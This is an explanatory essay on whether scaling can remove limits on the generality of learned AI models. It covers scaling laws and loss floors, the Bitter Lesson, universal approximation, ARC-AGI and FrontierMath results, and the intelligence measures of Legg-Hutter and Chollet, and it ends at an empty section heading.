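# Whether Learned AI Models Face Limits on Generality That Scaling Cannot Remove

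## What learned models, abstraction and scaling are, and three kinds of limit

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from data. Engineers write a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the formula's outputs fit a collection of examples. The language models behind chatbots work this way, and so do most programs that label photographs or transcribe speech. A tax calculator is not a learned model, because a programmer chose every rule in it.

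Much of the progress of learned models has come from scaling, which means adding parameters, training data or computation (including computation when the model is used) without changing the kind of method. Some researchers hold that a model trained on data can never be fully general, because every model leaves out part of what it describes and every learner needs assumptions that its data cannot supply. Richard Levins raised an earlier version of this concern in biology in the 1960s, when he argued that a model cannot be general, realistic and precise all at once. Other researchers answer that more data and computation have repeatedly overcome such limits, or that the limits apply equally to humans.

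Generality here means the range of targets or tasks that a model covers, and a claim about generality has no clear meaning unless it specifies that range. A chess program, for example, can handle every legal position but no other task. Precision means how narrowly a model specifies its values. A forecast of 21.4 degrees is more precise than a forecast of "between 10 and 30", even if only the second forecast is correct.

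### From examples to parameters

A language model, for example, is trained on a long string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of the string and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The procedure uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter so that the loss would have been slightly smaller, changes them all, and repeats the process on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model of this sort, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

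The training distribution is the set of cases the training data was drawn from, together with how often each occurs. Chinchilla was trained on a mixture of 45% pages from one large web collection, 30% books, 10% pages from another web collection, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia. The same documents in other proportions would make a different training distribution. A model with a low average loss on this mixture may still have a high loss on text that is rare in it.

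Data alone never determine what a learner should do with a new case. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 fits both the rule "double it", which gives 8 next, and the rule "add one, then two, then three", which gives 7. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over the other. This bias can come from the shape of the model's formula, the training procedure or the starting values of the parameters, and the no-free-lunch theorems formalize the need for it. One natural bias is a preference for simple rules. Theoretical work usually measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity because one line of code prints them. For a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of tosses can reproduce it.

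### Targets, abstraction and idealization

Philosophers of science have long studied models that people build by hand, and their terms apply to learned models too. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the part of the world that a model represents its target, or target system. The target of a city map is the city. The map leaves out the height of the buildings, the trees and the traffic, but these omissions don't make anything on it false. Leaving features out is called abstraction, and so is the simplified description that results.

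The same map also contains falsehoods. At a scale of 1:20,000, a street ten metres wide should be half a millimetre across, which is hard to see, so the mapmaker draws it one millimetre across. At the map's scale, that width represents a street twenty metres wide. Idealization means describing a target in a way known to be false. The encyclopedia's example is a model of motion on an ice rink that assumes the ice has no friction. Many models both omit details and idealize. The textbook model of the solar system omits nearly everything about the planets and treats them as perfect spheres.

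Philosophers disagree about the border between the two. Some reserve "abstraction" for descriptions that are incomplete but true. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, allow that an abstraction can be false if it omits something that makes a causal difference. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. For example, a map without one-way signs is only incomplete for a walker, but it can lead a driver onto illegal routes. The first usage is more convenient for learned models because it helps separate what a model leaves out from what it gets wrong.

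Philosophers also disagree about whether idealizations can always be removed. An engineer can add friction back to the ice rink model one correction at a time, but Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss idealizations that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole model. This difference matters for scaling because scaling refines a model without changing its kind.

A language model's target is less obvious. It could be the text itself, meaning which tokens follow which and how often, or the world that the text is about. Training loss measures how well the model fits the text. It is only indirect evidence of whether a model that fits the text well also fits the world well.

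### The scaling law and its floor

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and summarised the results in one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss at the end of training, averaged over tokens. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A sets how much loss a model's finite size adds, and a sets how fast that added loss shrinks as N grows. B and b do the same for finite data. E is the loss that remains as N and D both grow without limit. All five constants come from fitting the curve to the training runs.

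Corrected values have replaced the 2022 constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published plot, refitted the same formula and got a clearly better match. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the 2022 team confirmed, and rounding in the printed exponents had added further error. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

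These values give the loss for a model of Chinchilla's size. Seventy billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, and dividing 482.01 by that gives a model-size term of 0.082. The same calculation gives 0.075 for the data term. Adding both terms to E gives a loss of 1.974. To make the loss easier to picture, the last column of the table converts it into the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies this conversion to the floor.

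| Parameters N | Tokens D | Size term | Data term | Loss L | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 7.2 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 6.6 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 | 6.3 |
| without end | without end | 0 | 0 | 1.817 | 6.2 |

Each step down from one finite row to the next takes about a hundred times more computation, because training computation grows roughly with N times D. By the third row, the distance to the floor is about as large as the standard error of E itself (0.03), so the distances at the bottom of the table are very uncertain. These rows also lie far outside the range of the runs used for the fit.

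Later work has kept the general shape of the formula but criticized the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts behind the 2022 analysis were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this hardly changed the fitted constants. The rule of thumb from that analysis, twenty training tokens per parameter, also held up, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but does poorly at predicting runs with fifty times more computation than any it was fitted to.

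Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced part of the problem to adding the size term and the data term. In the measured runs, raising size and data together lowered the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest, whereas simple addition implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. Their replacement raises the sum of the two terms to a power k and then adds E, so it keeps a floor on the loss, as the original formula does. On their own set of runs, the average error for the largest models fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. On a second, independent set, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%.

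### What the floor means

The best a model can do when predicting tosses of a fair coin is to give each side a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. The model has then learned everything there is to learn about the coin, but its loss is still well above zero. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same point about an omniscient predictor. In general, the loss is the sum of the data's own uncertainty, called entropy, and a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce only the penalty. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the loss falls towards the entropy as the penalty shrinks.

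Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E this way, as the "entropy of natural text". On that reading, a loss that levels off at E does not by itself mean the model has failed to capture anything, because people finish the same sentence in different ways and a perfect model would reflect that variation.

But this reading assumes that an infinitely large model of the kind in question could match the data distribution exactly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. If it were false, the fitted E would include both the entropy and the error that even an infinitely large model would make, and the curve alone would not show how much each contributed. A levelling curve therefore does not prove that the models have failed or that they have succeeded.

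A model whose loss is near the floor can still have useful things left to learn. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and retrained them to classify photographs. Classification kept improving smoothly with model size, even at sizes where the image-generation loss had almost stopped falling. What the larger models learned in achieving those last small reductions in loss helped them tell objects apart.

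E also depends on the set-up. In the same experiments, the floor varied with image resolution, from 3.12 per token for images eight pixels across to 2.20 for images thirty-two pixels across. For text, it depends on context, as a person guesses the next word better after reading the previous chapter than after reading one line. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimated the best achievable loss for different context lengths and found that it falls as the context grows, quickly at first and then more slowly.

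The choice of formula matters as well. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code. The 2022 formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while a more flexible formula fitted slightly better and gave a floor of zero. It is hard to believe that code has zero entropy, since programmers choose variable names freely, so the formula that fits better within the measured range is probably a poor guide to much larger scales. For general text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates to 0.593 bits per byte, against 0.638 for the best released model in its comparison. The size of this apparently small gap depends entirely on the extrapolation. These figures are not directly comparable with 1.8172, which is loss per token.

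### Three kinds of limit

A per-model limit means that every model fails at some task, but a larger model may succeed at that task. This is very different from there being one task that every model fails. Printed maps have a per-model limit. Each map has a smallest mark, and it omits any alley narrower than that mark. A larger sheet can show that alley, though it will omit something smaller still, so no alley has to be missing from every map.

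A common limit is a task that no model of a given kind can do. For example, no flat map of the whole Earth, at any size, can show all distances in true proportion, because a sphere can't be flattened without stretching. The limit applies only to flat maps, since a globe can show these distances correctly. The 2022 scaling formula has the same kind of limit. It adds a size term to a data term, and no choice of those two terms can express the interaction that Videau and colleagues measured. A different formula solved this problem, which more training runs would not have done.

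A set-up limit is a ceiling fixed by the sensors, the data or the training objective. A mapmaker who works only from aerial photographs cannot mark the tunnels, whatever the size or type of map, without sending someone underground. For missing input in general, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, identifies the ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. No model of any size or design can exceed it, because processing an input can lose information about the answer but never add any. Supplying the missing facts, for instance by letting the model search a database, raises the ceiling. Majumdar allows that some uncertainty may remain whatever facts are added, as in creative writing, where the "right" output depends on the reader's taste.

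A training objective can limit a model in the same way. If a quantity is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, a model trained to predict it with a single number that minimizes average squared error will predict about 5, a value that never occurs. More data only brings the prediction closer to 5. Training the model to predict the probability of each value instead removes the problem.

The scaling formula contains two of these limits. A model of any fixed size can't bring its loss arbitrarily close to E, but whatever small distance from E it fails to reach, a larger model trained on enough data can reach, so this limit is per-model. If E really is the entropy, no model of any size can get below it unless someone changes the data or the context.

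Each argument in the following sections falls under one or more of these labels, which determine what the argument rules out. A proof that every learner fails at something does not identify a task that larger learners must also fail. A common limit does identify such a task, though another kind of method might succeed at it. Neither scale nor a cleverer method can overcome a set-up limit, although a better sensor might.

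## The case that scaling general learning methods removes apparent limits

Researchers who expect scaling to overcome the limits of learned models argue mainly from history. Experts have repeatedly said that a task required human insight, and then a program with little such insight and a great deal of computation has done the task. The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton claims that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject.

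### The bitter lesson

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as though the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

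His evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible continuations, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced the detectors researchers used to write for edges and simple solid shapes.

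Sutton finds the same pattern in each field. Researchers build in what they know, the program improves, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning instead. He argues that progress levels off because the world is complex, and whatever a programmer writes down about space, objects or symmetry covers only a small part of it.

The worry that abstractions leave things out can also be an argument for scaling. A programmer's insight is a simplified model, and its omissions stay fixed until someone rewrites the code. A learning system also leaves things out, but more data and computation can change what it omits.

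Two recent results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, a series of tests begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, fit the pattern. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of only 75 million parameters that the company's researchers designed around the layout of these grids. The company reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after four hours on one chip, but only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the two versions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The comparison is rough, because the two teams may not have used the same tasks. Still, the hand-chosen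 structure produced an impressive gain on ARC-AGI-1 with little compute, and most of that gain disappeared on ARC-AGI-2.

None of this shows that a learner can do without assumptions. Sutton's vision example keeps convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Convolution is an inductive bias that people chose. His cases support the claim that methods with weaker assumptions and much more computation beat methods with stronger assumptions and less computation.

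### What a large enough network can represent

The universal approximation theorem gives a mathematical reason to think that size could matter so much. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989, and Moshe Leshno and three colleagues extended it in 1993 to roughly the form given here. Let K be a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space, let f be any continuous function from K to the real numbers, and let σ be any continuous function of one variable that is not a polynomial. Then for every tolerance ε greater than zero there are a whole number n, vectors w₁ to wₙ, and numbers b₁ to bₙ and c₁ to cₙ such that

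$$\left|\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,\right|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }K$$

The sum is a neural network with a single layer of n units. Each unit weighs the inputs x by its own w, adds its own b, and passes the result through σ. A common choice of σ is the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. So for any continuous target on a bounded region K, and any tolerance, however small, some network stays within that tolerance everywhere in K. A network of a given size will miss some of these functions, but a large enough network can approximate any one of them. In the terms used earlier, the limit is per-model and not common.

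The guarantee holds only on K. Suppose the target is x², K runs from 0 to 1, and the network uses rectifiers. With one input, the network's graph is made of straight pieces. Four equal pieces with their ends on the curve give a largest error of about 0.016, and a hundred pieces cut that to 0.000025. But at x = 10, where the right answer is 100, the first network continues along its last piece and gives 16.75, while the second gives 18.91. Adding more pieces between 0 and 1 moves the answer towards 19. Extending K to 10 and training again moves the problem beyond 10. No finite rectifier network follows x² along the whole number line, because its graph always ends in a straight line. All such networks share this limit, but a one-line program that multiplies x by itself doesn't have it.

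The theorem also gives no bound on n. If a function never changes faster than its inputs do, approximating it to within a tenth by recording its values on a grid takes roughly ten points for one input, ten billion for ten inputs, and 10^100 for a hundred inputs. Rectifier networks can improve on the grid, but for the worst functions of this type their size still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A small photograph has thousands of inputs. Networks can label photographs only because the functions needed for that task have far more structure than the worst case, and because the networks' biases happen to suit that structure.

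The theorem also doesn't show that training will find good parameters. It guarantees that they exist, but training works from a finite set of examples and may never reach them. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, and a big enough lookup table can too. Nobody expects general intelligence from a lookup table, so something beyond this theorem must explain the success of neural networks.

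### Memory, tools and computation at the time of use

The network in the theorem computes its answer in one pass, but a network can do much more when it can take many. Suppose a network can do only one column of schoolbook addition. Its input is two digits and a carry, which makes 200 possible cases, and its output is one digit and a new carry. It cannot add two fifty-digit numbers on its own. But if a loop feeds it one column at a time, stores each digit it produces, and returns the carry to it, the network can add numbers of any length that the storage can hold, with no change to its parameters.

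Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape, and one suitable set of rules can run any program. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, bases a wider argument for general intelligence on Turing's model. Language models similarly write out intermediate steps and read them back before producing the next token. A model that can also run code and save files has reliable arithmetic and storage, so it can square any number that fits in that storage. The usual limit on computing x² therefore applies to a single pass through the network and not to the whole system.

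In practice, storage is finite and models make mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work, it completes a thousand-step calculation without error only about 37% of the time.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, shows how much memory can affect a model's score. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. A program called a harness shows the model the screen and passes its moves to the game. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move and cut off older material. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*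 (2026) shows one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with both changes. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so much of its apparent inability to reason was due to lost memory.

Chollet accepted such settings as fair if their developers had not made them for the benchmark and every customer could use them. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial with Duke University that shows why. With a harness that people had written for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

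Extra computation also has diminishing returns for a fixed model. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of original and very hard mathematics problems in four tiers. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports an October 2025 test in which GPT-5 had thirty-two attempts at the problems in the first three tiers. The share solved at least once rose from 29% after one attempt to 46% after thirty-two, but the last doubling of attempts added only 1.5 percentage points. A hundred more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solution. Epoch AI estimated a ceiling below 50% for GPT-5 and below 70% for all the models it had tested combined, though it noted that such runs can't distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it has a tiny chance of solving. These ceilings applied to the models of that month,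 and eleven months later a newer model solved nearly everything in the hardest tier.

### Predicted barriers that fell

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to a majority of the available points within six months of its release.

| Model | Result reported | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
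| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

These percentages measure how few moves a model needs compared with a person, not the share of games it wins. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the person's moves to the model's, with a maximum of 1, so a model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the commentator Alberto extended the trend in July and projected saturation by the end of the year. That projection was too cautious for one harness and may still prove right for the other.

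*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because it comes from a minimal harness that is the same for every company's model. The second harness lets a model use memory features built by its developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage, including The Next Web's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. It also points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the first at maximum effort.

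Before the release, ARC Prize staff predicted that machines would need many more moves than people, even in games the machines eventually solved. They had designed the test to expose this gap, but their prediction failed within half a year. On the second harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

Something similar happened in mathematics. Epoch AI opened FrontierMath's fourth tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each spent weeks on one. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the best model scored about 5% at the start and that Epoch AI's website suggested some of the problems might resist AI for decades. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao had earlier guessed that even the third tier would hold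 out for several years. By September 2026, according to the article, Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth tier and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

That figure comes from OpenAI, and the test had changed in the meantime. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Under Epoch AI's standard conditions, models can run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to part of it. That access did not visibly help an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

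A correct answer doesn't always come from the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model seems to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. But Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

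### Whether scale deserves the credit

The models in the table differ in method as well as in scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The memory features behind the 99.9% are a separate piece of engineering. A score for the finished product can't show how much each of these contributed.

Targeted practice may also explain part of the gain. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did well on games with common mechanics but worse than the older model on games that combined rules in less familiar ways. Witness is one person's benchmark and does not cover Astra, but this result is what one would expect if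 some of the progress is narrower than the headline score suggests.

Two prominent researchers doubt that scale alone will be enough. An article in the AI publication Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". One argument for this view is that people need much less experience to learn. The article's writer passed a driving test after 50 hours of practice, while the software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

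LeCun proposes a different training objective. His joint embedding predictive architectures compress what they observe into a simpler description and predict how that description will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. A robot running one of these systems moved objects it had never seen before. But the systems still learn from data and need a lot of computation, so LeCun objects to one way of learning, which hardly affects Sutton's thesis. According to Transformer, there is so far little hard evidence that scaling is coming to an end.

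The psychologist Gary Marcus disagrees with Sutton more deeply. In a lecture reported by R&D World, he argued that the mind consists of different parts that work in different ways, and he recommended hybrid systems and specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. He also said that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and that the trend had already begun to fade. He is right that they are only observations, and the 2022 scaling formula predicted much larger training runs badly. His examples of fading were Meta's Llama 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and the results in the table have overtaken them. Those results came partly from new methods, so they don't settle what scale alone would have done.

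Sutton later praised Marcus's criticism of language models, which Marcus presents as a conversion. But "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton's 2019 essay, ends with a wish for systems that can discover things as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, so someone can fully accept the essay's argument and still think that language models are the wrong thing to scale.

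### What a record of success can refute

A single success refutes the claim that no learned model can do a particular task. Astra refuted the expectation at ARC Prize in this way by using few moves. Claims of a limit in principle are usually either that each model has its own limit or that all models share one, and neither implies that any benchmark includes the task in question.

A run of successes is strong evidence against the view that learned models meet limits nearly everywhere, but almost no evidence against the view that there is a limit somewhere. Suppose researchers pick 20 of 1,000 tasks at random, and models master all 20. If models can do all 1,000, this outcome was certain. If exactly one task is beyond them, it still had a probability of 98%, so the result hardly helps to decide between these two possibilities. If half the tasks are beyond them, the probability was less than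 one in a million.

Benchmark tasks aren't chosen at random, which weakens the inference further. Designers need tasks with known solutions or answers that a computer can check. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that Astra has it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in the spring that fast gains on the test would be real progress towards general intelligence. The two statements are consistent, because progress towards human-level generality doesn't prove that a system has reached it. Human-level generality also covers a narrower range than all possible tasks.

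Reports of success are selective too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that people announce the open problems AI has solved and keep quiet about its failures. Their own test uses a list, fixed in advance, of 68 unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each attempt at a problem. Astra solved two of them and the four other systems solved none. Scores on the fourth tier of FrontierMath also began at about 5%. A low score on a new test does not establish a permanent limit, just as a high score on an old test does not establish unlimited generality. To show that some task defeats learned models of every size, a sceptic has to name the task or at least prove that it exists. Models' success on other tasks would not refute such a proof.

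## The case that no intelligence is general

Some critics reject the ideal of a fully general learned model because they think no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. Yann LeCun said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. If he is right, learned models lack generality just as every other intelligence does, and scaling cannot change that.

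Whether he is right depends on what "general" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses. Universal generality means success in every environment that a computer could simulate. Human breadth means competence across the tasks that people do. Adaptability means learning unfamiliar tasks quickly. An intelligence can have one of these without the others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast but can't do much yet, so it has adaptability without breadth.

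### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an agent that notices a bias in the coins can do better. Their formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

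$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits. The power of 2 is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a thirty-bit program about one in a billion.

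An average over all environments must give some more weight than others, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their aim but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

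On this measure Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in even the simplest other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the top score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, applies the same weights, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a practical test is hard to build for a similar reason.

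Even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation, doesn't succeed in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move brings the largest possible reward and going right brings nothing, while in another the directions are swapped. Each environment is trivial for an agent that happens to start in the right direction. But an agent has to choose before it has learned anything, so even unlimited computation can't ensure that it does well in both. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves more generally that whenever one agent outscores another in some computable environment, there is a different environment in which the order reverses.

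Universal generality in the strict sense is therefore impossible, and the formula replaces it with a weighted average. But a program's length depends on the programming language, so K and the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here K is in an exponent, so a twenty-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

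Leike and Hutter showed how large this effect can be, using a version of the measure in which scores lie between 0 and 1. One of their constructions puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment like the left-or-right one. An agent that starts left then scores more than 0.999 and an agent that starts right scores less than 0.001, whatever else either can do. Weights that favour the swapped environment reverse the ranking.

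Another construction gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A version of AIXI with these weights will follow the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is close to zero, so it never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the policy is bad enough, this AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. An agent that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a machine chosen to favour it.

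Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they know of no criterion that picks out the natural ones. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard. Deep Blue would probably rank low on any machine that wasn't chosen to favor it, but the order of two broadly capable agents with similar scores might change with the machine. The choice of machine works like an inductive bias on the part of whoever measures intelligence.

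### Speed of learning new tasks

The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises this definition for moving attention from results to the process that produces them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made the idea more precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the data or practice it receives) and how far the new situations differ from those it has prepared for. If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

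Chollet doesn't treat skill alone as evidence of general intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or adding training data. He describes a program that stores situations with good responses and meets each new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it can master any video game, but its ability to generalize never improves. He thought OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had much the same weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, yet within days of its public release, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

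In 2019 Chollet thought all deep learning models generalized in this local way, though he allowed that later ones might do better. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some now do, unless practice on similar games explains most of the improvement.

Chollet applies the same standard to people. Physical fitness is general in that a fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but nobody is fit enough for the surface of Venus. He thinks human cognition is similar. People shown a few dots on a page quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of them, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining dot. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, three dimensions less well and four hardly at all. Chollet concludes that general intelligence comes in degrees and only relative to a scope, so absolute generality is an unsound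 goal.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the ARC-AGI tests may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. This is more a problem for the tests than for the definition of intelligence as efficiency, which would apply as well to learning plumbing as to solving puzzles.

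### The case for specialization

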